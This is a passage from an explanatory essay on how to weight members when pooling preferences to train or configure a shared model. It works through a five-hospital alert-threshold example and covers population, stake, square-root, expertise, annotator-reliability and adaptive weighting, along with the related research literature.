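Weighting the hospitals by the number of people they serve gives an *x* of 7.2 instead of 10. The hospitals reported the same numbers in both cases, so those numbers can't show which calculation is right. To decide, someone has to compare the harm of an error at one hospital with the harm of the same error at another.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would base that comparison on a theory of justice, and they allow gains and losses to badly off people to count for more. Angell and Huseby object that this can give a badly off person who is barely affected more say than a comfortable person whose life plans depend on the result. That objection has little force against the formula in the theorem, which gives almost no weight to someone with almost nothing at stake unless the priority for the worst-off is extreme. Their stronger objection is that people disagree about what justice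 requires, so weights based on one answer exclude people who hold other views from a decision they should share. The five hospitals would face this problem because they can't measure stakes without judging how bad missed cases and false alarms are, which is what they disagree about.

A narrower definition of stakes would leave less to argue about. Warren's *Equity social justice and the all affected principle* ties claims to essential interests in self-determination and self-development. A patient's survival would clearly count under that approach, but a hospital's wish to keep its existing software might not. Tanasoca's *Proportionality in its place* considers moving the weighting from the vote to internal deliberation, where B would take C's larger stake into account when deciding what to ask for. No auditor would have to measure the stakes, but C would depend on B's goodwill.

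### Permanent minorities

Stake weights protect a minority with a lot to lose, but not one that has ordinary stakes and is always outnumbered. Suppose the consortium holds ten yes-or-no votes that matter equally to everyone, and C and E disagree with A, B and D every time. C and E serve 20% of the people but lose all ten votes. They do better when the hospitals average numbers instead of voting, because including them raises the population-weighted mean *x* from 7.5 to 10.

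Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca have proposed a scheme that would help with the votes. As Angell and Huseby describe it, everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them. In a version for hospitals, each hospital could get points equal to ten times its population weight and divide them among the ten votes. C and E would have 200 points between them, and the others 800. If the others put 80 points on each vote, C and E could put 100 on each of the two they cared about most and win both. Their share of the votes won would then match their one-fifth share of the people. They would have to keep their choice secret, since A and B could block them by moving a few points to the same two votes.

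Such a budget also discourages exaggerating one's stakes, because points spent on one decision aren't available for another. Angell and Huseby acknowledge that it would probably be easier to run than a system that measures everyone's stakes. They still reject it as an ideal, because people with equal voting resources may have unequal control over the decisions that shape their own lives. A hospital that cares about all ten votes would have less say on each than a hospital that cares about only two.

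### When a hospital speaks for everyone it serves

When a hospital reports a single position, that position carries the weight of everyone the hospital serves, including those who disagree. A majority of people can therefore lose under two-tier aggregation, even when hospitals are weighted by population. Suppose the hospitals vote on a proposal to lower the alert threshold, and each votes as most of the people it serves would.

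| Hospital | People served | Share in favour | People in favour | Hospital's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300,000 | 45% | 135,000 | No |
| B | 450,000 | 48% | 216,000 | No |
| C | 100,000 | 90% | 90,000 | Yes |
| D | 50,000 | 60% | 30,000 | Yes |
| E | 100,000 | 90% | 90,000 | Yes |

The proposal has the support of 561,000 people out of a million, but A and B vote it down with 75% of the weight. That weight includes the 351,000 people at A and B who support the proposal. Equal votes would pass it by three to two, but only by luck, and in general they allow worse failures. Bare majorities at C, D and E could impose a policy that 12.5% of the people support, whereas under population weights a winning policy needs at least 27.5%, from bare majorities at B and C.

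The simplest fix is to let each hospital split its vote. If A cast 45% of its weight for the proposal and 55% against, and the others split theirs in the same way according to their own people's views, the total in favour would be 56.1%, which is the share of people who want it. Similarly, for *x*, each hospital would report the average among its people. The population-weighted mean would then be the average over all one million people.

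Medians don't have this property. If 51% of B's people want an *x* of 10 and 49% want 30, their median is 10 but their average is 19.8. The consortium's *x* would be 10 with the median and 14.4 with the average. A management decision may be even less representative than a median, as the gap between patients and professionals in the bowel-scan interviews suggests.

Some patients can't state a view because they are unconscious or very young. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose giving such people's share of power to the trustee most likely to take proper account of their interests. A hospital is an imperfect trustee for its patients on this question because it pays the nurses who answer false alarms and may let that cost influence its *x*.

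### The square-root rule

If hospitals can't split their votes, population weights give people at large hospitals more influence than people at small ones. Lionel Penrose worked this out in 1946. Suppose a hospital serves n = 2j + 1 people, each votes yes or no, and the hospital casts its whole weight for the majority. One person decides the hospital's position only when the other 2j people split evenly. If each of them votes as if by tossing a fair coin, independently of the rest, the chance of an even split is

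C(2j, j) / 2²ʲ ≈ 1/√(πj) ≈ √(2/(πn)),

where C(2j, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* people out of 2j. The chance is about 0.36% for a person at D, with 50,000 people, and 0.12% for a person at B, with 450,000. B is nine times larger, but the chance there is only three times smaller, because it falls with the square root of the population.

A person's influence on the consortium is the chance that they decide their hospital's vote multiplied by the chance that the hospital's vote decides the result. To give everyone the same influence, each hospital's voting power must be proportional to the square root of its population. B should therefore have three times D's power. Equal votes would give a person at D three times the influence of a person at B, and power proportional to population would do the reverse.

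The square-root weights are 26.4% for A, 32.3% for B, 15.2% each for C and E, and 10.8% for D. The mean *x* is about 11.0, which makes the threshold 8.3%. These weights don't remove the reward for splitting. If the consortium counted C and E as one hospital of 200,000 people, *x* would fall from 11.0 to 10.2.

Penrose's argument is about voting power rather than weight. In a simple majority vote, square-root weights give A and B 29% of the swings each and the other three institutions 14% each. These shares are much closer to the target than those under population weights, which give B 57% and D 4%.

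Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków looked for a majority threshold at which each European Union country's voting power would match its voting weight. For 27 member states, they found that square-root weights with a threshold of about 61.6% give citizens of every country nearly equal influence. This proposal became known as the Jagiellonian compromise. Under it, Germany would have had only about 14 times Malta's weight, though it has about 200 times as many people. Poland argued for square-root weights in 2007, but the EU chose a double majority of countries and population instead.

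The rule depends heavily on the assumption that people's votes are like fair coin tosses. If each of 100,001 people votes yes with a probability of 51% instead of 50%, the chance that one person's vote is decisive drops from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 200 billion. Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi found in 2004 that real elections are typically less evenly balanced than fair coin tosses would make them. Their results suggested weights proportional to population raised to the power 0.9 rather than 0.5. For the five hospitals, this gives an *x* of 10.2, close to plain population weighting.

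The rule also assumes that each hospital casts one undivided vote. If each hospital instead reports the average *x* of its people, and these reports are averaged, population weights already give everyone the same influence. A person who raises her own *x* by 1 raises the result by one millionth, whether she lives near B or near D. Penrose's argument then gives no reason to prefer 11.0 to 10.

### How much people within a hospital agree

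In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) look for the weights that maximize the expected total benefit to all citizens, without requiring equal influence. When all citizens care equally strongly, a country's best weight is the expected number of its people who agree with its vote minus the number who disagree. If 62% of a country's people typically agree with its vote and 38% don't, its weight is 24% of its population.

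A small, united hospital can therefore deserve more weight than a large, divided one. Suppose C's 100,000 people usually split 62 to 38, a surplus of 24,000, while D's 50,000 people all agree, a surplus of 50,000. D should then have about twice C's weight, despite having half as many people.

Barberà and Jackson give an example with three countries of one, one and three people. Each person is equally likely to prefer either of two options, and each country votes for the option most of its people prefer. A person gains 1 if her option wins and loses 1 if it doesn't. Weights proportional to population let the country of three decide every vote, and the expected total benefit is 1.5. The best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, which let any two countries outvote the third and raise the expected total to 1.75. The option most people prefer loses in 6 of the 32 possible combinations of preferences under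 proportional weights, but in only 2 under the best weights.

They connect the weights to population by dividing each country into blocks. People in the same block always agree with one another, and different blocks vote independently. If blocks are the same size everywhere, larger countries have more of them, and the best weights grow roughly with the square root of population. If every country has the same number of blocks, the best weights are proportional to population. With blocks of 50,000 people, hospital D would have one block, C and E two each, A six and B nine. The best weights would then be 1 each for C, D and E, about 1.9 for A and 2.5 for B. If each hospital's people formed a single block, the weights would be 1 for D, 2 each for C and E, 6 for A and 9 for B.

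The choice between square-root and proportional weights thus depends partly on facts that surveys could help establish. Barberà and Jackson compared both models with the voting weights that the EU agreed in the Nice Treaty of 2000. The model with equal blocks of one million people explained 96% of the variation in those weights, and the model with weights proportional to population explained 81%. This shows which assumption the treaty resembles, but doesn't test whether that assumption is true of Europeans. They suspect the truth is somewhere in between, because small countries probably have fewer blocks than large ones, but more than one.

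In their result, the best weight also depends on how closely a representative's vote follows what people want, so a large country under a dictator who ignores public opinion may deserve less weight than a small democracy. By the same reasoning, a hospital whose managers never ask patients should get less weight. The best weights can also be so unequal that one country decides every vote alone, as the largest does when three countries have one, one and seven equal blocks. The proof assumes that preferences in different countries are independent, which is doubtful for hospitals C and E because they share an owner and have similar rural patients.

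### Weighting people inside preference training

Developers who have judgements from individuals can weight people directly instead of treating each hospital as a single voter. But they often don't know which group each judgement came from. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* shows how to estimate the groups' sizes from the comparisons alone. It defines a group as all the people who share a favourite answer. Everyone in a group prefers that answer to each of its rivals, so the group's share of the population can't be larger than the answer's lowest share of support against any one rival. The model then gives each answer with a probability proportional to that upper limit.

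In the earlier colour example, two people put red first and three put blue first. Red's worst result in a pairwise comparison is 40% support, against blue. Blue's worst is 60%, and green's is zero because everyone prefers red to green. The model answers red 40% of the time and blue 60%, matching the sizes of the two groups. A hospital with 60% of the judgements would get its favourite answer 60% of the time.

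The limits can overstate support for a compromise answer. Suppose 40% of people rank three pieces of advice in the order "come in", "call tomorrow", "wait a week", and another 40% rank them in reverse. The other 20% put "call tomorrow" first and split evenly on which answer comes second. The limits are then 40%, 60% and 40%, so the model says "call tomorrow" 43% of the time, although only 20% of people rank it first. Some consortia might welcome this, since nobody ranks that answer last, but it isn't proportional. Populations with different true shares can produce identical comparisons, so no method that uses only comparisons can always recover those shares. With ten possible answers, no such method can guarantee every group more than a fifth of its proportional share.

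The method limits how much a group can gain by lying. A group with 20% of the people can't push its favourite above 60% by misreporting, and it can usually achieve much less.

One experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films to compare how often the worst-treated group's favourite appeared with that group's share of people. The favourite appeared 49% as often as the group's share would require under the proportional method, and never under standard RLHF or Nash learning. But people preferred the proportional method's choices to random ones only 60% of the time, against about 78% for standard RLHF. Developers can adjust the method to trade proportionality for popularity, but no setting can fully achieve both.

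The results for language models were weaker. With simulated preferences among ten colours, the worst-treated group got about 9% of its share, compared with almost none under direct preference optimization. On ordinary instructions, the figure rose from 38% to 50% for groups that wanted different styles of answer, but only from 13% to 14% for groups that wanted different levels of expertise. Another language model simulated those groups' preferences, so the experiments didn't test real disagreement between communities.

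A proportional model also gives patients different advice by chance. This may be acceptable for film recommendations, but two patients with the same chest pain could reasonably expect the same advice. The alert threshold has to be a single number, so the method would in effect pick one hospital's threshold at random.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, choose who supplies the judgements by sortition, the kind of lottery that citizens' assemblies use to form a small group that resembles the public. They started with 1,394 people who had rated answers for PRISM, a public dataset that records its raters' demographics. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age to match American adults. Every panel the lottery could draw had 145 people and met the quotas, and the person least likely to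 be selected had as high a chance as possible.

Sana and colleagues trained models in two ways. The "Hard Panel" used only the judgements of one panel drawn by the lottery. The "Soft Panel" used everyone's judgements and weighted each person by their chance of selection. Both methods averaged each person's comparisons first, so people who rated more got no extra weight. They proved that the Hard Panel's training objective, averaged over all possible panels, equals the Soft Panel's.

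The test used 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on in an earlier project. A language model wrote 3,000 questions from the principles and ranked the trained models' answers. At eight billion parameters, the Hard Panel version beat the version trained on all the raw data in 61.8% of comparisons, while the Soft Panel version beat it in only 52.0%. Both versions also beat the raw-data version at smaller model sizes, and the Soft Panel's advantage grew with model size.

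Since the two methods have the same objective on average, the difference between 61.8% and 52.0% probably isn't due to demographic balance. The experiment used only one panel, and the lottery may have happened to pick a good one. Training also repeated the panel's 5,737 comparisons about ten times as often as the 57,750 in the full dataset, though the ranking held when the researchers shortened the panel's training. The Soft Panel's small advantage over the raw-data version can't be attributed to demographic balance alone either, because the raw-data version also gave prolific raters more weight. The panel matched US demographics, but only 56 of its 145 members came from the American part of the dataset.

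A later version of the work, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second preference dataset and finds that the benefit depends on the data. The Hard Panel was still the best on PRISM, but the Soft Panel was more competitive where choosing a panel meant discarding higher-quality judgements. The hospitals could easily face that situation, because a panel of 145 that matched the million people they serve would include 29 from C and E together and about seven from D, and would leave out most of the judgements from A's experienced annotators.

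## Weighting by expertise

*Expertise weighting* gives more weight to more competent members, unlike a panel drawn by lottery, which gives experienced annotators no extra weight. The consortium either measures competence or presumes it from credentials. In the five-hospital example, D's forecasts are right 90% of the time and C's 60%, so D gets more than five times C's weight.

A hospital may be good at predicting what will happen to its patients, knowing what they want, or judging what is right, such as how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one case. Later events can test its predictions and a survey can test its claims about what patients want, but neither can test its judgements of what is right.

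A hospital that is good at one of these skills may be bad at another. Suppose a survey finds that A's patients would accept 12 false alarms per true case and C's patients would accept 22. If A's managers had guessed 4 and C's 20, C's managers would know their patients' preferences better than A's do, although C forecasts worse. A survey makes such guesses unnecessary, so this skill matters mainly for questions that nobody has asked patients.

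Coyne recommends a separate training pipeline for each kind of question. Knowledgeable annotators would judge whether a medication dose is correct, the community's views would settle whether a phrase is offensive, and a representative group would decide how a chatbot handles political controversy. Coyne argues that developers shouldn't treat the answers as evidence where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter.

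### The jury theorem and log-odds weights

The mathematical case for expertise weighting begins with a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, every voter has the same chance *p* of finding it, and the voters' errors are independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, if *p* is above one half, adding voters raises the majority's chance of being right toward 100%. With a *p* of 0.6, a majority of five voters is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98%. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less reliable.

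Real voters differ in ability. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, worked out the best rule for such a group. If errors are independent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, a weighted majority vote is most often right when each voter's weight is proportional to

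log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

The formula comes from the rule for updating odds. A "yes" from a voter who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely when the answer is yes as when it is no, so it multiplies the odds of yes by nine. A "yes" from an 80% voter multiplies them by four. If the votes are independent, these factors multiply together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A voter who is right half the time gets no weight. A voter who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the opposite answer.

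Shapley and Grofman consider a group of five in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. One strong member alone is right 90% of the time, a simple majority 87.7%, and the best weighted vote 92.7%. Under that weighted vote, the two strong members decide whenever they agree, and the majority of the other three decides when they don't.

If the five hospitals make independent forecasts for the same patients, a simple majority is right 87.1% of the time, less often than D alone. Log-odds weights raise this to 91.2%. With these weights, D's side wins if A, B, or both C and E vote with D.

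### Why these weights don't fit *x*

| Hospital | Accuracy | Odds of being right | Natural log of the odds | Weight | *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 | 26.4% | 4 |
| B | 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.85 | 16.2% | 10 |
| C | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 7.7% | 20 |
| D | 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 | 41.9% | 6 |
| E | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 7.7% | 20 |

With these weights the mean *x* is about 8.3 and the threshold 10.8%, so a patient with a 10% risk triggers no alert. The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation is a mistake because the accuracies measure forecasting and *x* is a value judgment. The log-odds theorem applies to a group whose members all want to find the correct answer. Nitzan and Paroush assume members with "identical objectives" and different abilities, and *Small Panels of Experts in Dichotomous Choice Situations* assumes experts who share "a common system of norms". Hospitals whose *x*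 ranges from 4 to 20 meet neither condition.

The calculation also applies the theorem's weights to the mean *x*, which is an average of numbers, although the theorem covers a vote between two options. When people average independent, unbiased estimates of a quantity, the best weights depend on how widely each person's errors scatter. Nobody can measure the scatter of C's errors about *x* without knowing the true *x*.

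The weights do belong in an earlier step, when the hospitals estimate a patient's risk. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* likewise treats the preferences of whoever decides separately from the competence of the advisers. Suppose B, C and E forecast that a patient will deteriorate, and A and D forecast that she won't. If both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, the odds of deterioration are now

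(2.33 × 1.5 × 1.5)/(4 × 9) ≈ 0.146,

which is a risk of 12.7%. Expertise properly determines that number. Whether 12.7% justifies an alert still depends on *x*: it does for B, C and E, and doesn't for A and D.

The starting odds also matter. If only one in ten such patients deteriorates, the same forecasts imply a risk of 1.6%, and none of the hospitals would want an alert. Rare outcomes also distort the accuracy figures. A forecaster who always predicted "no" for those patients would be right 90% of the time, the same as D. Before crediting D with skill, the consortium should have all five hospitals forecast the same patients and should score accuracy separately for those who deteriorated and those who didn't.

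D's knowledge could still affect *x* indirectly, since *x* depends partly on facts. The hospitals could pool their evidence on how much harm delaying treatment causes, giving D's estimates more weight, and then each restate its *x*.

### Cooke's method

The best-tested form of expertise weighting is the *classical model* of the statistician Roger Cooke. Decision-makers have used it for nuclear safety, volcanic hazards and food-borne disease, where they need numbers that nobody can yet observe. As *Expert Elicitation* describes it, the experts answer the questions of interest and also calibration questions from their own field, whose true answers are known or soon will be. The weighting works as follows:

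1. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.
2. An analyst scores the expert's statistical accuracy, meaning how well the true answers fit the stated probabilities. An expert whose 90% ranges miss half the time scores badly.
3. The analyst scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges.
4. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight when the analyst averages everyone's probability distributions.

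*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collected 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts stated probabilities that a standard statistical test would reject. Cooke and colleagues set the weights using about 80% of each study's calibration questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen by chance about once in five million tries. An earlier review, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found performance weights ahead in 32 of 33 studies, but that count used the same questions to set and test the weights.

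Much of the improvement in single-number predictions comes from combining the experts' whole distributions instead of averaging their medians. One question asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to 200 with either performance weights or equal weights. Across all the studies, averaging the medians gave a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted ones. When distributions were combined, performance weights therefore cut the typical error by only about 12% compared with equal weights. The five hospitals might gain more by asking one another for ranges than by negotiating over weights for their forecasts.

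Critics have asked whether experts who do well on the calibration questions are really better or just lucky. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel, a thousand times per study. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average accuracy score should have ranked in the top 5% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. Judging by their figures, the differences between experts could be pure chance in about a fifth of the panels. Cooke is assessing his own method, though he has published the data.

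Individual weights can be very unstable even when the method works on average. In a study of ice sheets with 16 calibration questions, the analysts recomputed the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from 0% to 100%. The hospitals would have a milder version of this problem. If D's 90% accuracy came from 50 test forecasts, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 82% to 98%, and its weight from 33% to 56%.

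Cooke's method can't be extended to *x*. To write a calibration question about *x*, the analyst would need to know the right *x* for some past case, and the hospitals disagree about past cases too.

### Shared errors

Forecasters who never talk to one another can still make the same mistakes, because they rely on the same evidence, methods and training. Hospitals that all use the same commercial sepsis score will tend to miss the same patients. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for how many independent experts a group of *J* correlated ones is worth:

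J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, five experts are worth 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth less than two. Correlations aren't always that high. Cooke and colleagues cite an analysis of older studies in which very few experts had strongly correlated errors.

Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting correlated voters into blocs, working out each bloc's accuracy, and applying the log-odds weights to the blocs. If C and E always make the same forecast because their owner supplies the software, the second forecast adds no information, and the pair should share the weight of 0.41 that each would get alone. Anyone who still applied the weights to *x* would lower it from 8.3 to 7.3.

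Some patterns of error even favour two-tier aggregation. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, nine voters form three districts, and each voter has a 60% chance of being right. One unidentified voter in every district is always wrong, and the other two are usually right. A majority of all nine is right 88.6% of the time, while a majority of the district majorities is right 90.5% of the time. The advantage depends on this unusual pattern, in which voters in the same district tend to make different mistakes.

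Shared errors also mean the most accurate members don't always make the best group. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* finds that in large forecasting groups, diversity trades off linearly against individual accuracy. C may forecast poorly overall but notice warning signs in rural patients that A and D both miss. Weights based only on individual accuracy would undervalue C's contribution to the group.

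### Can anyone be an expert on values?

If some people are better judges of right and wrong, the consortium could weight *x* by that skill instead of by forecasting. The philosopher Peter Singer defended moral expertise in 1972. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People often reach bad moral conclusions because they reason poorly, use confused concepts or lack relevant facts.
2. Moral philosophers have training in argument, know the concepts and have time to gather the facts and think.
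3. They should therefore make fewer such mistakes and reach sound conclusions more often.

This argument needs some standard of soundness, but it doesn't have to assume moral facts independent of all human opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that jury theorems could use a standard that a society has constructed, as long as it existed before the vote. If the hospitals had already agreed on principles for weighing harms, some members could be better than others at applying them.

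Sceptics reply that there may be no correct *x*, and that even if there is one, nobody can tell who is good at finding it. A good forecaster has a track record, but building one for a moral expert requires knowing the correct answers, which are what the institutions disagree about. D is the expert if the correct answer is 6, but C and E are if it is 20. Moral experts may still exist, but a consortium can't base weights on a skill it has no neutral way to detect.

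There is also evidence against the third step of Singer's argument. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas swayed their judgements about as much as it swayed other people's. Training apparently didn't protect them from this irrelevant influence. But the experiment tested quick judgements of hypothetical cases, and Singer's argument relies partly on philosophers having time to think.

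Medical experts often disagree on questions that involve values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found that board-certified psychiatrists couldn't reach reliable consensus on whether a chatbot's responses were therapeutically appropriate, and attributed this to different clinical philosophies. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians marked whether each choice in 50 clinical cases promoted a given value, violated it or was neutral. Pairs of physicians agreed 59% of the time on average. Most of their disagreements were about whether a choice affected the value at all, and few were about whether it promoted or violated it. For *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians chose between pairs of answers to medical questions and were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance.

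Physicians agree more easily on whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), a panel of physicians agreed on most of these labels. These studies used different tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a consortium that decided to follow doctors on *x* would also have to choose which doctors to follow.

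A more modest claim is that clinical ethicists, who advise hospitals on difficult cases, reason better about values even if they have no special knowledge of what is right. They know the relevant law and earlier cases, notice when a discussion has left out someone's interests, and can spot inconsistencies. For instance, an ethicist might find that A sends an emergency team to any patient with a 5% risk of cardiac arrest. If a false call is about as bad in both cases and the harms to be prevented are similar, that policy implies an *x* of 19, and A would have to explain why its *x* for the shared model is 4.

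That skill is a good reason to include an ethicist in the discussion, but a weaker reason to give the ethicist a vote or to give more weight to a hospital that employs one. Good reasoning removes mistakes, but two hospitals that reason flawlessly from different priorities will still reach different numbers. The consortium could estimate how much of its disagreement comes from mistakes by collecting the *x* values again after a discussion with the ethicist. If the range narrowed from 4 to 20 down to 8 to 12, mistakes would be a likely explanation for the earlier spread, though pressure to agree could also narrow the range.

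### Credentials and power

A consortium that can't measure competence may infer it from a hospital's university status, publications or specialist staff. Wealthier hospitals tend to have more of these credentials. They may also score higher on measured accuracy, since a rural hospital with fewer laboratory tests and patchier records will forecast worse even if its staff are just as able. Expertise weights give a person served by D 23 times the weight of a person served by B, compared with nine times under equal votes. They give the least weight to C and E, the hospitals most worried about missed cases.

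The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people are more competent than others but rejects giving them power on that basis. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he argues that nobody can identify the more competent people beyond reasonable doubt, so those shut out of a decision could rightfully object. The entry adds that a proxy such as a university education may be misleading. Expertise weighting leaves C with 7.7% of the weight, so C isn't shut out, but it would have 20% under equal votes and can fairly ask what evidence justifies the difference.

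Supporters can answer that measured performance is fairer than reputation, and some evidence suggests that the two differ. Knowledge (XXG), an online copy of Wikipedia, describes a few studies in which experts' ratings of one another correlated negatively with measured performance. It also mentions a comparison in which weights based on citation counts did about as well as equal weights. If the hospitals want to weight their forecasts by expertise, they should set the weights by testing the forecasts, not by reputation.

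Weighting by credentials can also miss relevant knowledge. Coyne notes an argument from standpoint epistemology, the study of how social position affects what people can know, that often only people in a particular situation can foresee how a decision will harm them. C's one night nurse may know more than any professor at A about the harm a false alarm does at C.

### Weighting human raters by reliability

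Preference training raises the same questions about individual annotators. Some are careless or don't understand the task, and developers would like to give their answers less weight. There is usually no answer key, so the software has to estimate the right answers and the annotators' reliability together.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) adapts a statistical technique from 1979. The method assumes that each pair of model outputs has a hidden true preference, which may be a tie. The software estimates these preferences from the raters' votes and calculates how often each rater matches them. It then re-estimates the preferences, giving more weight to raters who match more often, and repeats the process until the estimates stabilize. Training then gives the most weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

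The method usually helped. When Huang and colleagues added it to direct preference optimization, a Llama model's win rate on a benchmark of hard questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but a Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Gains were much larger with another training method, which had been unstable on the noisier of two datasets. These win rates measure general answer quality, so they can't show whether the model still reflects raters with unusual views.

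On one dataset, the method raised the share of pairs it classed as ties from 12% to 29%. Training leaves ties out, so many contested comparisons are dropped from the training data. Huang and colleagues say that the hidden preference is a statistical device and isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer, but in training it does impose one.

The five hospitals show how such a method can mistake values for errors. Suppose each hospital says whether it would want an alert for the same ten patients, and nobody makes a mistake. Two patients have risks below 4.8%, four between 4.8% and 9.1%, two between 9.1% and 14.3%, one between 14.3% and 20%, and one above 20%. If the majority verdict serves as the truth, the hospitals' scores are:

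| Hospital | Its own threshold | Matches with the majority | Apparent reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| B | 9.1% | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| C | 4.8% | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| D | 14.3% | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| E | 4.8% | 6 of 10 | 60% |

B would score 100% with any set of patients, because its threshold is the middle one and the majority always agrees with it. Log-odds weights based on these scores would let B alone decide every case. C and E look like the worst raters, although each applied its own standard perfectly.

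The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes models that give each annotator a single number for how closely their choices track a shared hidden reward. A careless annotator and a careful one with different values can both get a low number. Quality checks based on agreement have the same flaw, and *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that they reward developers for removing dissenting annotators. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research in which disagreement persisted as ratings accumulated, whereas it would have faded if it were only noise. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) makes a similar point about experts and treats their disagreement as something to study rather than remove.

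One remedy is to estimate reliability within groups. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) do this in *NUTMEG*, which assumes that each group of annotators has its own correct answer to each question, and that a reliable annotator usually gives their own group's answer. They tested it on 150 simulated annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group. As the two groups disagreed on more questions, standard methods stayed accurate about the majority's views but became steadily worse at recovering the minority's. NUTMEG recovered both, though it was less accurate for the minority, which had less data. Its estimates of the annotators' competence correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for the most similar older method.

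If the five hospitals used this approach, each hospital would form a group. A nurse at C who clicked at random would get less weight than other nurses at C, but C's share of the total wouldn't change. The method requires a record of which group each annotator belongs to, and it assumes that each group has only one sincere answer. If nurses and physicians at C disagreed, the smaller profession's views could still be treated as errors, unless the hospital registered the two professions as separate groups.

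Another remedy is to test whether each annotator is consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes asking the same question again later, reworded and with the answers reordered, and giving less weight to annotators whose choices change. C would pass this test as easily as A, because it doesn't depend on knowing the correct answer or what the majority chose. It can't catch every bad rater, since someone who always picks the longer answer is consistent. It could also penalise a nurse who changed her mind after thinking harder.

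## Giving more weight to members the model serves badly

*Adaptive weighting* gives more weight to members that the model serves badly, and the software recomputes the weights during training. A consortium can fix weights based on data, population or expertise before training starts, because those are traits of the members. Adaptive weights depend on how well the model serves each member as it trains, so nobody knows them in advance. Instead, the members agree on a formula and on a way to measure how well the model serves each of them. For example, C might start with a fifth of the weight, gain more while the model serves C's rural patients badly, and lose the extra once the model improves for them.

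In the five-hospital example, the simplest measure of how badly the model serves a hospital is the gap between the shared *x* and the hospital's own. Weighting by data volume gives an *x* of 7, which leaves C and E with a gap of 13. The most protective form of adaptive weighting minimizes the largest gap. It sets *x* halfway between the lowest and highest positions, at (4 + 20)/2 = 12, so no hospital is more than 8 away.

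The equally weighted mean is also 12, but only by coincidence. If B and D both changed their *x* to 4, the mean would fall to 10.4 but the midpoint would stay at 12. The midpoint doesn't depend on how many hospitals or people hold a position, so C and E gain nothing by registering separately, and A gains nothing by splitting or by labelling more cases. But B, which serves 450,000 people, could move anywhere between 4 and 20 without changing the result.

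### Priority and equality

The usual moral argument comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who set it out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In outline:

1. Fair terms are the ones people would choose if they didn't know which position they would occupy.
2. People who have no idea how likely each position is should guard against the worst one.
3. They would therefore choose the terms that make the worst position as good as possible.

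A hospital that didn't know whether it would turn out to be A or C might choose 12 on these grounds. Harsanyi disputed the second step. He thought that people in this situation should treat every position as equally likely, which leads to the average instead. He also objected that Rawls's rule lets a tiny gain for the worst-off outweigh a huge loss for everyone else. Prioritarianism is a milder view that gives extra weight to gains for the badly off but lets large enough gains for others outweigh them.

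Giving priority to the worst-off differs from seeking equal outcomes. Suppose the model is 90% accurate at A and 70% at C. Lowering its accuracy at A to 70% makes them equal but helps nobody. A prioritarian would see only a loss. Rawls's rule, read strictly, ranks the two outcomes equally because the worst result hasn't changed. Only someone who values equality for its own sake would find anything good in the change.

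Engineers often judge fairness by equality. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) call one model fairer than another if its performance is more uniform across members, though they also try to keep the average up. Donahue and Kleinberg's egalitarian fairness similarly limits the ratio between members' errors. A consortium that tracked only the spread of scores could report progress while the model got worse for A and no better for C, so it should track C's own score as well.

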